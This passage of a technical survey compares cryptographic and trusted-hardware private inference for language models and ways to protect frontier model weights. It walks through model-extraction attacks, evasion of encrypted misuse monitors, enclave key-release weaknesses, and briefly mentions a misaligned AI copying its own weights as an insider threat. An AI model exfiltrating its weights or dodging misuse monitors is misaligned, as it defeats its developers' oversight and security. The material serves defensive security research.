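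### Homomorphic inference on several GPUs

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running encrypted 128-token prompts through Llama-3-8B. Processing one prompt took 85.3 seconds on a single RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, and 21.6 seconds on eight. It took 59.2 seconds on four A100s, the same number and type of GPU as in the NEXUS figures, whereas Das and colleagues calculate about 28 minutes for a single query with NEXUS. By the same rule of proportion, the 70B estimate for one query would fall from four hours to less than nine minutes.

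That comparison is rough, since the two systems use different approximations and may have processed inputs of different lengths. TurboFHE's run also stops at the model's final internal values, before the step that chooses a token. But the improvement is probably real, because much of it comes from better use of the hardware. For BERT-base, You and colleagues ran the published program of an earlier system, THOR, on one A100 in 24.6 seconds. THOR's developers had reported 602 seconds.

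Adding GPUs helps less than it does for ordinary inference. The encryption scheme works with very large numbers, which it stores as remainders after division by many small primes. For example, the remainders of 17 after division by 5 and 7 are 2 and 3. To double the number, one GPU can double the 2 and another can double the 3, giving 4 and 6, the remainders of 34. But if a later step needs the remainder after division by 11, neither GPU can compute it alone, so they have to exchange data. Every rotation of the slots and every multiplication of two ciphertexts includes such steps.

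Bootstrapping, which refreshes a ciphertext, has many of these steps. You et al. found that eight H100s completed one bootstrapping only 1.63 times as fast as a single H100. Giving each GPU whole ciphertexts instead avoids most of the exchanges, but the GPUs may repeat one another's work. TurboFHE measures how long each operation takes on a given machine, then searches for a good mixture of the two methods. On Llama-3-8B, eight GPUs were 3.7 to 4.0 times as fast as one, so the client waits less, but the provider uses about twice as much GPU time per query.

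In Cerium, programmers divide the work by hand. You et al. ran one of the 32 blocks of Llama-3-8B on eight H100s, using Cerium's own homomorphic program. The block took about 1.9 seconds with Cerium and 1.7 seconds with TurboFHE's plan for the same program. At those rates, the whole model would take about a minute with Cerium and 55 seconds with TurboFHE. The program that TurboFHE used for its fastest results needs 25 seconds on the same GPUs, so the choice of homomorphic program matters more here than the division of work.

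Attention compares every pair of tokens, so a prompt 16 times as long needs 256 times as many comparisons. *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, which runs BERT-base on 2,048 tokens. The server knows the weights, but it must convert them to the ciphertexts' number format before multiplying, which makes a 16-bit weight about 110 times as large. BERT-base has only about 110 million parameters, but its converted weights take up more than 700 GB.

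Encryption also increases the amount of data passed between GPUs. The internal values for 1,024 tokens take up about 2 MB unencrypted and 1.3 GB encrypted. When Gong and colleagues divided the work between two GPUs by primes alone, the program ran 2.25 times slower than on one GPU. AEGIS keeps data on the same GPU if later steps will combine it, and overlaps the remaining transfers with computation. With this arrangement, four GPUs were 3.86 times as fast as one.

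*FESC* reports that AEGIS still needed more than 77 minutes on four GPUs for 2,048 tokens, while its own system took 77.3 minutes on one A100 and 36 minutes on four. FESC is faster because it replaces the transformer with Mamba, a type of network whose work grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. To use it, a provider would have to train and serve a Mamba model instead of a transformer. The client must also stay online because FESC computes the non-linear steps with multiparty computation.

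### Generating text under encryption

The TurboFHE and AEGIS results are for a single pass through a model. In earlier systems such as Cachemir, the client has to decrypt the scores and choose every token itself to generate text. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes AR-HE, which also chooses each token under encryption, so the client can go offline until the answer is ready.

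On GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, AR-HE took 544 seconds per generated token on one H100. It first needed 4,630 seconds to process a 32-token prompt. Of its optimisations, an encrypted cache of keys and values saved the most time, and together they cut the number of bootstrappings per token from 11,751 to 1,072. Keeping the client involved in the computation would have saved the server only 2.2% of its time and required the client to stay online for 4.7 hours to receive 16 tokens.

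Kanpak and Unat used random weights, because running time does not depend on the weights' values, and they make no claim about the quality of the text. They compared the tokens chosen under encryption with those chosen by the same model running unprotected. In a smaller test network, the encrypted version chose a wrong first token at one of 13 prompt lengths, probably because of an approximation error in softmax. The client must also fix the length of the answer in advance, because the server cannot see when the model has finished.

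For Llama-3-70B, they project 15,668 bootstrappings per token for a context of 33 tokens, even with the cache. At their measured 368 milliseconds each, this takes 1.6 hours per token, so a 500-token answer would take at least 33 days. The true time would be longer because the estimate counts only bootstrappings, which took about 73% of the measured time on GPT-2 small. The work per token also grows by a factor of 42 as the context grows from 32 to 2,048 tokens.

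Faster software would also reduce this time. TurboFHE completes a bootstrapping on one H100 in 18.8 milliseconds, about 20 times as fast as the library that Kanpak and Unat used. The two use different encryption settings, so TurboFHE's bootstrapping cannot simply replace the other. If it could, the bootstrappings would take about five minutes for one token of the 70B model and about 41 hours for the 500-token answer.

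## Which approach can protect what users send to frontier models

At the projected speeds, generating one chatbot answer with a 70B model under a cryptographic protocol would take hours or weeks. Trusted hardware slows inference by a few percent, and several large companies already use it to run AI features for ordinary users. Cryptography alone is also in production use on millions of phones, but for look-ups rather than language models.

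### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles the Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Before sending a request, the phone checks the server's attestation against a public log of the software Apple has released. The servers keep no user data between requests, and the only log data that can leave them is in fields Apple approved in advance. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced in 2024 that anyone could examine the system using a security guide and a virtual research environment, which boots a PCC server image on the researcher's own computer.

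Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's own buildings, so users had to trust Apple alone. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the extension to Google Cloud, announced in June 2026. Google operates the machines, which use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. Apple writes and signs the software. This is arrangement B. The Next Web reports that the rebuilt Siri uses a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, about 90 times the 13B record for cryptographic systems, though Apple's announcement does not give the model's size.

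Two of Apple's additions address forged attestation. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet, and it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. If these checks work as Apple describes, someone who used the TEE.fail method to steal an Intel key from a second-hand server would also need a place on the ledger and a second vendor's signature. The checks would not stop a chip maker that built a backdoor into its own product.

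Outsiders can also inspect the software that runs beneath the model, because Apple and Google built an open-source host stack for the service, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. Apple has promised to publish all the software and give researchers access to live servers. However, it said the protections would ramp up over a summer preview, so early users did not have all of them. InfoQ (2026) reports that the companies have not disclosed which cloud regions are involved.

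Attestation shows a phone which program a server is running, but that program may have flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the software that sets up a PCC server as it boots. An attacker who could supply the server's configuration could write files with full privileges. The researcher used the flaw to send telemetry, including telemetry about inference, to an outside server. Apple paid $150,000 for the report. The researcher found the flaw through Apple's virtual research environment, which is some evidence that public inspection works, but the flaw is also evidence that a genuine, published program can fail to work as promised.

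### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar service in November 2025, initially for Pixel features such as Magic Cue's suggestions and summaries of voice recordings. The service runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the supporting servers run in AMD enclaves, while the TPUs sit on a "hardened" platform that has no administrator logins and that Google considers comparable to an enclave.

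The security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute for Google. Its review, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), shows that the phone encrypted its request using a public key built into its software and did not check the hardware's signature itself. Google's key store let a server use the matching private key only if the server had a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages jobs across Google's network. Borg Prime issued the token after checking the server's attestation, so the phone relied on Google to check its own servers.

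Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue administrator, even one who controls many servers. It does not protect them against Google acting as a whole, because Borg Prime could authorise a modified server that copied every request. They call this power unavoidable, since whoever builds the chip can build in a way to extract the data. That is true of the chip, but outside checks can reduce the risk of a forged token, as Apple's arrangement with several vendors shows.

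The audit also had limits. It left out the phone apps and the AMD-based platform under the enclaves. The FABRICKED attack later broke the AMD technology that platform relies on. Google demonstrated crashes over a shared screen to show that they would not expose user data. Anderson and colleagues could not confirm Google's statement that only three programs handle raw user data.

By September 2026, Google had published a tamper-proof public record of its Private AI Compute server software, an updated technical brief and another independent audit, according to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026). Devices will be able to check that the software is authentic before sending data, which brings the service closer to PCC.

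In the same announcement, Google says it plans to add an encrypted store of personal context, which would increase what a successful attack could expose. Until now the service has erased everything at the end of a task. Only the user's devices will hold the keys to the new store. When the model needs the context, the device will connect to an enclave, which will decrypt the data, answer the request, save anything new and encrypt the data again. An attacker who broke into the enclave during a request could then get whatever part of the user's history it had decrypted, as well as the request itself.

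### Other services

Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025, to run features such as message summaries without giving Meta access to the messages. It uses AMD's protected virtual machines with confidential NVIDIA GPUs, sends requests through an outside relay to hide users' network addresses, and records fingerprints of its software with a third party. Its dependence on AMD exposes it to the same class of attack as Google's front-end servers, so users' safety depends on how quickly Meta installs firmware updates. TikTok engineers presented Private Verifiable Compute, a design with similar aims (Sun and Guzzo, 2026, in *Private AI*).

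Businesses can also rent the hardware. Besides Azure's preview, Google Cloud offers a preview with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, and InfoQ reports that DigiCert, a company that issues security certificates, provides attestation independently of Google. Google has also announced its first confidential TPU system, which uses AMD host processors, although TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that key security details remain unpublished. A customer can run an open model on such a machine and keep prompts from the cloud provider, but can run a closed model there only if its owner agrees.

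Users of ordinary chatbots have less protection, because their prompts are encrypted only on the way to the provider, which then decrypts them. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that its long-term plans included client-side encryption for ChatGPT messages.

### Where phones already use cryptography

Since iOS 18, released in 2024, iPhones have used homomorphic encryption to look up information about an unknown caller without revealing the number to the server, and to recognise landmarks in photos.

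Suppose a server has four entries, 5, 0, 7 and 2, and a client wants the third. The client encrypts the list (0, 0, 1, 0) and sends it. The server multiplies each encrypted number by the matching entry and adds the products, which gives an encryption of 7. It processes all four entries the same way, so it can't tell which one the client wanted.

Matching a photo works similarly. The phone runs a small model that turns the landmark into a list of numbers, then encrypts the list. The server multiplies it by each known landmark's stored list, as in the linear layer of the earlier examples, to get an encrypted score for each landmark. If the phone's list is (3, 1) and the stored lists are (2, 3) and (1, −4), the scores are 9 and −1. The phone decrypts the scores and picks the highest, so the server doesn't have to compare encrypted numbers.

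Tasks like these suit cryptography because they are a single linear layer. A look-up in a database with a million entries of 128 numbers each needs 128 million multiplications, about as many as GPT-2 small needs for one token. But AR-HE had to refresh its ciphertexts 1,072 times for that token, while the look-up can use parameters that need no refreshing. The phone does the non-linear work on unencrypted data.

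Searching a large database still takes substantial computation, because the server has to process every entry or it would learn something from the ones it skipped. For landmarks, Apple divides the database into groups of similar entries, and the phone tells the server which group to search. This avoids most of the computation but reveals something about the photo, so phones also send decoy queries and route all queries through a relay that hides their IP addresses.

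A language model's non-linear steps can't be offloaded to the phone as efficiently, because they occur in every layer. However, a phone could run a small model locally and use encrypted look-ups to fetch facts from a large private search service. This would hide the question from the service, but the user would have to rely on a weaker model.

### What neither approach hides

Encryption alone does not hide the length of a message. Anderson and colleagues found that Google's service added no padding, so an observer could infer the length of each request and response. When there are few possible answers, the length can reveal which one was sent, since "yes" is longer than "no". If the client pads every message to a multiple of 1,024 bytes, messages of 300 and 900 bytes look the same, though this adds a little traffic.

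Chatbots leak more information when they send their answers piece by piece. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces were enough to recognise conversations on a chosen topic. A confidential GPU doesn't prevent this, because the leak is in the network traffic. AR-HE avoids it because its server always generates the full length that the client fixed in advance, but this wastes computation when the answer is shorter.

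Timing can also identify people. If a phone requests a summary each time a call ends, someone who knows when the calls ended can look for matching requests. Google's service sends traffic through relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly, so the inference server receives requests without the users' network addresses. The relay companies can see the addresses but can't read the requests.

The service still has to stop one device from sending millions of requests, so it uses blinded tokens. In a toy version, the issuing server signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and keeping the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it and taking the remainder again. The client picks the token 5 and disguises it by multiplying it by 2³, which gives 40, or a remainder of 7. The server checks that the device hasn't asked too often, signs the disguised token and returns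 28. The client divides by its disguise factor, 2, and gets 14. Since 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, the client has a valid signature on a token that the issuing server never saw. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits.

Anderson and colleagues found that timing in the relay could identify a user under particular conditions. They rated the weakness hard to exploit, and Google replied that each user is hidden among the traffic of many others. That protection is weaker when a service has few users or when traffic is low, such as late at night.

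Sharing a machine creates another leak. Inference software often keeps the key-value cache of a recent prompt and reuses it when a new prompt starts the same way. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee et al., 2026) lists leakage between customers among the dangers of this reuse. A customer could send a guessed opening, and a faster reply would suggest that someone else had recently sent the same words. An enclave does not prevent this if both customers use the same one. The operator can give each user a separate cache, but then saves less computation. Homomorphic encryption avoids the problem because each client's cache is encrypted with a different key, so the server cannot reuse it for anyone else.

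The model's answer can also reveal the input when someone else receives it. Duddu and He consider a patient document owned by one party and a question from another. The model needs to read the whole document, and a cleverly worded question may get it to repeat details the owner wanted to hide, even with perfect encryption. Duddu and He train the model to resist such questions and run a second program in the enclave that checks each answer and rewrites any that reveal protected details. This lowered performance on other tasks by less than six percentage points.

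AI agents can also expose user data through the tools they use. Apple says its new Google Cloud servers handle requests in which the model uses tools. If a tool runs outside the protected hardware, its operator sees what the model sends to it. Running the tool inside is sometimes practical. Chrapek and colleagues ran a document search and a language model together in enclaves and lost about 7% of the speed.

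### Looking for misuse in prompts that nobody can read

Providers of powerful models search their traffic for people planning attacks, committing fraud or probing the model's safeguards. A provider that can't read prompts loses the means to investigate. An automatic classifier will miss new kinds of misuse, and engineers usually discover what it missed by reading conversations. Anonymous tokens make misuse even harder to detect, because the provider can't tell whether ten harmless-looking requests came from one person who split a harmful task into pieces.

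The argument against letting reviewers read prompts is that a dishonest employee or an intruder with an employee's password could use the same channel, and a court order could force it open. Most users whose prompts pass through it have done nothing wrong, and a classifier can refuse a request without a human reading it.

Trusted hardware allows a good deal of compromise between privacy and screening for misuse. A classifier can run in an enclave next to the model and block answers without telling anyone. Google already does something similar in Private AI Compute, where every response passes through a group of enclave servers called AI Safety Modules, which check it against Google's policies and look for copyrighted text, according to Anderson and colleagues. The enclave could also report how many requests it blocked. Google's technical brief describes a method for collecting usage statistics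 that shows the company only anonymous aggregates, and this count could be collected the same way.

The harder choice is whether the enclave should ever send a flagged prompt to a person. OpenAI's plans from November 2025 combined client-side encryption with automated detection of safety problems, and reserved human review for serious cases such as threats to life. An attested program could enforce such a rule, and clients could check the rule before sending anything. But a provider could widen what gets flagged by changing the classifier's weights, so the attestation would have to cover the weights as well as the code. Publishing the weights would let anyone confirm the policy, but it would also let an attacker search offline for prompts that get past the classifier. If the provider published only a fingerprint of the weights, clients could detect a change but couldn't tell what had changed.

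With homomorphic encryption, the server has to run the classifier on ciphertexts, and the verdict is encrypted under the client's key. The server cannot read it, and a client planning an attack would not report it honestly. The server can instead make the answer depend on the verdict. Let f be 1 for a flagged request and 0 otherwise. The server adds f·R to each number in the answer, where R is a large random number that the client doesn't know. If the answer is 9 and R is 5,000, an innocent client decrypts 9 and a flagged one gets 5,009, which is useless without R. But encrypted classifiers are approximate. A verdict of 0.001 instead of 0 would add 5 and spoil an innocent client's answer, so the server must do more multiplications to bring the verdict closer to 0 or 1.

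The classifier's running time is a smaller obstacle. A network the size of BERT-base takes about 25 seconds under encryption on one GPU, while the main model takes hours.

Two-party protocols can reveal a misuse monitor's verdict to the server alone, but most assume that the client follows the protocol. The server and client each hold a share of the verdict, and the two shares add up to it modulo 2. If the server's share is 1 and the client's is 0, the verdict is 1, but a client that sends 1 instead changes it to 0. Misuse monitoring exists to catch people who would cheat like this, so it requires security against malicious parties, which few published systems provide.

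The need to monitor for misuse favours trusted hardware over cryptography alone, and deployed systems do this monitoring with automatic filters. Filters may be enough for a service that summarises phone calls, but a provider has stronger reasons to want human investigation when a model could help an expert break into computer systems. Users then have to accept an exception to the promise that nobody else can read their prompts.

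### Choosing by task and adversary

| Task | What can protect the input in late 2026 | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a number or matching a photo | homomorphic encryption alone | a hint about which part of the database the client needs |
| Classifying a short text with a small model | either approach, if the user can wait about half a minute for cryptography | no proof that the encrypted answer is correct |
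| Chatting with a frontier model | trusted hardware | physical attacks and the chip makers |
| An assistant that remembers the user | trusted hardware, with keys on the user's devices | one successful attack can expose much more than one request |

For the two tasks that need a large model, the choice of operator matters as much as the technology. Trusted hardware defends well against eavesdroppers, other customers and individual employees, provided the operator installs security updates. It is weaker against the operator. A company that designs the chip, runs the data centre and writes the software can defeat its own protections, and a public software log mainly makes it more likely that somebody notices. A service that divides these jobs between companies and lets outsiders inspect the software is a better choice for clients worried about this.

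Court orders fall between these cases. An operator that stores nothing has no old prompts to hand over. A court could order it to change the software, but if clients accept only publicly logged programs, the change would be visible.

Trusted hardware gives little assurance against a government that can compel the chip maker or enter the data centre, and cryptography alone is too slow for a frontier model. Someone facing such a government, such as a journalist protecting a source, is better off running a smaller open model on a computer they control.

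## Which approach can protect the weights of frontier models

A user's prompt matters mostly to that user, but the same weights produce every answer, and a thief who copies them once has the whole model permanently. The research institute RAND estimates in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. It also reports at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The problem affects only developers who keep their weights secret.

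Three kinds of attacker might try to steal a frontier model's weights. A customer can send queries and read the answers, and may run a modified version of the client program. An insider, or an intruder using an insider's access, can read the memory and disks of the machines that serve the model. A state attacker can do all of this, and can also physically open servers, tamper with hardware before delivery, recruit employees and keep trying for years.

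### A customer who breaks the protocol

Gazelle and Delphi hide the weights from the client only if the client follows the protocol. According to *SIMC 2.0* (2022), *MUSE* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that a malicious client can reconstruct all of a model's parameters. The attack needs far fewer queries than the best attacks that use only the model's answers.

Such an attack is possible in Delphi, for example, because its garbled circuits use whatever mask the client supplies. After each linear layer, a circuit computes ReLU and subtracts the client's next mask. Suppose the last layer of a network is the same W = [[2, 3], [1, −4]], and the hidden numbers entering it are (4, 2). An honest client gets the answer (8 + 6, 4 − 8) = (14, −4), but cannot see or choose the hidden numbers.

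A dishonest client prepares the mask (5, 20) in the offline phase but tells the circuit that the mask is (4, 20). The circuit then subtracts 1 too little from the first number, while the rest of the protocol still removes the effect of (5, 20). The server in effect computes W·(5, 2), and the client receives (16, −3). Subtracting the honest answer gives (2, 1), the first column of W. If the client repeats the query and claims that the mask is (5, 19), it receives (17, −8), and subtracting the honest answer gives (3, −4), the second column. Three queries, including the honest one, recover the whole layer, and a last layer with n inputs takes n + 1 queries.

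Once the client knows the last layer, it can work backwards through the network. It can lie about its share of a layer's output, which shifts the numbers that enter ReLU. If it pushes all but one of them far below zero, ReLU turns those into zeros, and the client can calculate the remaining one from the final answer. It can then recover the second-to-last layer column by column, and repeat the process for earlier layers.

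MUSE closes this gap by ensuring that the client's input to each step is consistent with what it sent earlier. Tags like those that malicious-secure protocols attach to shared values can do this, but *SIMC 2.0* reports that MUSE needs at least 15 times the computation and communication of Delphi. Chandran and colleagues designed SIMC to reduce this overhead, but *SIMC 2.0*, which improves on SIMC, still describes it as far from practical. *SEEK* (2022) presents another extraction attack on protocols that mix cryptographic methods. *Fusion* (2022) defends against a cheating server instead, which doesn't protect the weights because the server already has them.

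A model owner can avoid the attack by choosing a design in which the client takes no part in computing the inner layers. With an enclave, three computing servers or non-interactive homomorphic encryption, the client sends one input and receives one answer.

### What the answers themselves reveal

A customer can also learn about the weights while following the protocol. If the model is a single linear layer with weight matrix W, the query (1, 0) returns the first column of W. Weights are harder to recover from a network with ReLUs, but the network behaves like a single linear layer as long as no ReLU switches between zero and nonzero. Researchers have used chosen queries to locate the switching points, and from these they recovered small networks almost exactly.

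The last layer of a language model is the easiest to extract. It turns a few thousand hidden numbers into a score for each of perhaps 100,000 possible tokens. Suppose a small model's last layer turns two hidden numbers, a and b, into three scores: 2a + 3b, a − 4b and a + b. Five times the first score plus the second minus eleven times the third is always zero, whatever the prompt. An attacker who collects many sets of scores can therefore see that they vary in only two independent directions, which shows that the hidden layer has a width of two. These directions also determine the last layer, up to a change of coordinates. The same algebra exposes masks drawn from a small fixed set.

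In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method through OpenAI's public interface and recovered the last layer of two older models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They did not recover the rest of the weights. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

Copying a whole frontier model exactly from its text output alone looks infeasible. A token chosen from about 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so a 500-token answer carries at most about one kilobyte. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up two terabytes, so an attacker would need at least 1.9 billion answers, unless the weights can be compressed. But a competitor may not need an exact copy. In distillation, which RAND lists with extraction among its 38 ways of stealing a model, the attacker trains a second model to imitate the first one's answers. The second model has different weights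 and may be weaker, but it can reproduce much of the original's behaviour.

No method of private inference can stop either attack, because both use only the model's answers. A proof of model privacy shows only that the protocol's messages reveal nothing beyond those answers, and an enclave that keeps the weights perfectly secret still has to send the customer the same text.

Hiding customers' queries can make the weights harder to protect. RAND recommends automated and manual screening for suspicious queries, and a limit on the number of queries from one account. At its two highest security levels, it also recommends rewriting answers before sending them and making every answer take the same time. A provider that cannot read queries faces the same difficulties with these measures as with monitoring for misuse, and anonymous tokens hide whether a thousand devices are working for one competitor.

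### Where the weights sit during inference

An insider can steal the weights more easily under most of the cryptographic designs, because the servers in Gazelle, Delphi, Cheetah and Cerium all hold them in readable form. Das and colleagues define model privacy as hiding the weights from the client, which does not stop an administrator from copying them out of the server's memory.

Plain Slalom does not protect the weights either, because its GPU needs W to do the multiplication. To hide the weights, the enclave might add a random matrix R to them, as it adds a mask to the input. With R = [[5, 1], [2, 6]], the GPU would receive only W + R = [[7, 4], [3, 2]]. For the input (3, 1), it would return (25, 11), and the enclave would subtract R·(3, 1) = (16, 12) to get W·(3, 1) = (9, −1). But computing R·(3, 1) takes four multiplications, as many as W·(3, 1), and the enclave cannot compute it in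 advance because the product depends on the input.

Four kinds of design do hide weights from the host.

Otak and PUMA split the weights into shares held on several servers, so an insider at one server sees only random-looking pieces. Each PUMA server holds two pieces, so with 64-bit numbers a 70B model needs 1.1 TB on each server, compared with 140 GB for one unprotected copy at 16 bits. The running time is a much bigger problem than the storage.

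Weights stay in use for months, which gives a thief time to break into one server after another. The servers can limit this risk by refreshing their pieces. If a weight of 3 consists of the pieces 10, 20 and 4 modulo 31, the servers can jointly add 5, −8 and 3, which sum to zero. The new pieces, 15, 12 and 7, still add up to 3, but old pieces from one server can't be combined with new ones from another to recover the weight. The thief therefore has to copy the pieces from two servers between one refresh and the next.

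The host can compute on weights under homomorphic encryption if someone else holds the decryption key. If the client held the key, it could read the weights if it ever got hold of the encrypted copy. If the model owner held the key, the owner would have to decrypt the answers and could read them. The client and the owner can instead hold shares of a joint key and decrypt each answer together, which requires some interaction between them.

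Encrypting the weights as well as the inputs makes inference slower than encrypting the inputs alone, because the server must multiply two ciphertexts instead of a ciphertext and a known number. A ciphertext is also usually twice as large as a plaintext converted to the same format. AEGIS's converted weights for BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters, took up more than 700 GB, so the encrypted version would need about 1.4 TB.

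**Disguised weights on an untrusted GPU.** Disguises like those in SOTER, TransLinkGuard and TwinShield are far faster than cryptography, but attackers have broken several of them. In principle, the trapdoored matrices that speed up mask preparation could serve as the matrix R above. Security would then rest on a stated assumption instead of an ad hoc disguise, but the enclave would still do some work for every weight matrix and every token.

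When the whole model runs on confidential GPUs, the weights stay encrypted until they are inside protected hardware, which is meant to keep the host's administrators out.

| Design | Speed | Evidence that it hides weights from an insider | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares on three hosts (PUMA) | about 27 minutes per token, projected for 70B | proof, if the hosts follow the protocol | two hosts that collude, or a thief inside both |
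| Weights under homomorphic encryption | slower than the minutes to hours projected for encrypted inputs | proof, under learning with errors | theft of the decryption key |
| Disguised weights (TransLinkGuard) | 18 tokens per second for Llama-3-8B, compared with 240 unprotected | attackers have broken several designs | algebra on what the GPU sees |
| Confidential GPUs | 4 to 8% slower on one H100 | no proof; vendors patch software flaws as researchers find them | an unpatched flaw, physical access or a forged attestation report |

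The approaches in the top two rows would be the obvious choice if they were fast enough, because they have proofs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic reject homomorphic encryption because it cannot yet handle the scale and speed of AI inference, and they base their design on enclaves.

### Releasing the key to an enclave

In one design, the model owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves a key service. The encrypted files can be kept in ordinary cloud storage. When an enclave starts, it creates a new key pair and includes the public key in its attestation report. The key service checks the report's signature and the fingerprint of the program. If both are correct, it decrypts the data key and re-encrypts it with the enclave's public key. The host carries all these messages but cannot open them. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes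 a similar procedure for running a provider's model on somebody else's machines, where the host also cannot read the prompts or the key-value cache.

With this arrangement, an insider gains nothing by copying the server's memory, so the key service becomes an obvious target. If the service belongs to the cloud provider, anyone who takes over the model owner's administrator account can edit the release policy and obtain the key. The cloud provider could also bypass the policy. The model owner can run the service on its own machines, but then it has to build a secure key store and check attestation reports correctly, which is difficult. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's last option is to put the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never exists outside protected hardware. They interpret RAND's requirements for its two highest security levels as including this.

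An insider who can change the enclave's code during the build could also add a function that sends the weights out, and the fingerprint would match the altered program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source gets exactly the same file, so that several parties can build it separately and compare fingerprints. The service must also refuse old versions. Otherwise a thief could start a retired enclave with a known flaw, pass attestation, receive the key and use the flaw to take the weights.

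The simplest attack is to find an unprotected copy of the weights. Training and fine-tuning usually happen outside any enclave, and in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' hardware and laptops. She expected developers to confine them to data centres over time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the unencrypted copy as soon as the encrypted one exists or training inside an enclave. Cryptographic inference has the same limitation, because protocols for serving a model don't protect the copy that training produced.

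### An attacker who can open the server

A stolen attestation key, like the ones in the TEE.fail attack, is a greater threat to weights than to prompts. To read prompts, the attacker has to draw each user's traffic to a fake enclave, but a single forged report can expose the weights. If the key service accepts the report, it gives the attacker the data key for encrypted files he may already have. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers may copy those files years before they can decrypt them.

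The key service can reduce the danger by accepting only machines on a fixed list, as Apple does for its servers in Google's data centres. This works best when the model owner, or a cloud provider it trusts, controls the building. It helps little on customers' premises, where NVIDIA's claim that the host cannot read the model holds only if the customer does not tamper with the hardware.

The best defence that does not depend on a chip's secrecy is a limit on outgoing data. Without one, two terabytes of weights could leave over a 10-gigabit connection in 27 minutes. A data centre serving 10,000 users at once, each at 30 tokens per second and 17 bits per token, needs to send only about 640 kilobytes per second. If a device in the network cable enforced that limit, a thief who used all of the permitted traffic would need 36 days to send the weights out, and every user would notice the interruption.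 A thief who used only 1% of it to avoid notice would need about ten years.

RAND includes hardware limits on output at its second-highest level. Some of the experts it interviewed considered them a very useful defence that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and harmful. The calculation above assumes a service that sends out only text. Sending images or video, or letting researchers move large files, would require a much higher limit, which a thief could also use. A network cap also doesn't prevent someone from physically removing a disk that holds the weights.

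### What RAND recommended and what followed

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels (SL) by the attacker that each should stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state hacking groups.
- SL5: most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

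Protection against insiders begins at SL3, mainly through strict limits on who can access the weights and software that lets people use them without copying them. At SL4, RAND adds confidential computing and asks for four independent layers of security in case some fail, rising to eight at SL5.

Experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not ready for production. RAND's requirements also go beyond what vendors sell. The enclave must resist physical attacks, generate and keep the key for the weights itself, and run only code that auditors have checked and signed. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks on memory from the threats their products are designed to stop, so the hardware behind today's confidential GPU services does not meet the standard on its own. RAND concluded that security level 5 (SL5) was not possible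 at the time.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a preliminary plan for reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It was written by members of a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI developers, chip providers and governments. The plan is meant to stop an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. It keeps the weights in isolated sections of a network that has no outside connections, with physical limits on outgoing data. Only people with the highest clearance may enter the protected area unescorted, and two people must always be present.

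Thiergart and colleagues are critical of current chips. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on the CPU's enclave to isolate memory and check code. They want GPUs that can deny the CPU access on their own, and they cite Ascend-CC, a research design that removes the CPU from the trusted part of the system. They also note that attesting individual programs leaves a gap, because a sequence of operations that are each authorised could still move the weights out. They count a misaligned AI model that tries to copy its own weights as another kind of insider, but their draft contains no measures specific to it.

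The SL5 draft describes a network for training models and using them inside the company, and its main example is a developer whose most valuable model does AI research internally. It does not describe a way to serve a public chatbot. RAND said that defending an internet-connected system against a determined state was not feasible with off-the-shelf products, and called for new devices that would hold weights and answer only narrow requests. A developer who accepts the draft's rules for a model would have to stop customers from using it or find another design for serving them.

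IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a US national programme. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels to the methods behind a model, which a competitor can learn from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Enclaves and encrypted inference can do little to prevent such leaks.

Developers have published designs more readily than claims about the level they reach:

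| Published work | What it would protect | Security level claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025 | weights and users' data during inference | none; explains what SL4 and SL5 would require of the design |
| NVIDIA | a provider's model on another operator's machines | none |
| Cohere | prompts and responses, from every party including Cohere | none |
| Thiergart and colleagues, 2026 | weights inside an isolated network | aims at SL5 by 2028 or 2029 |

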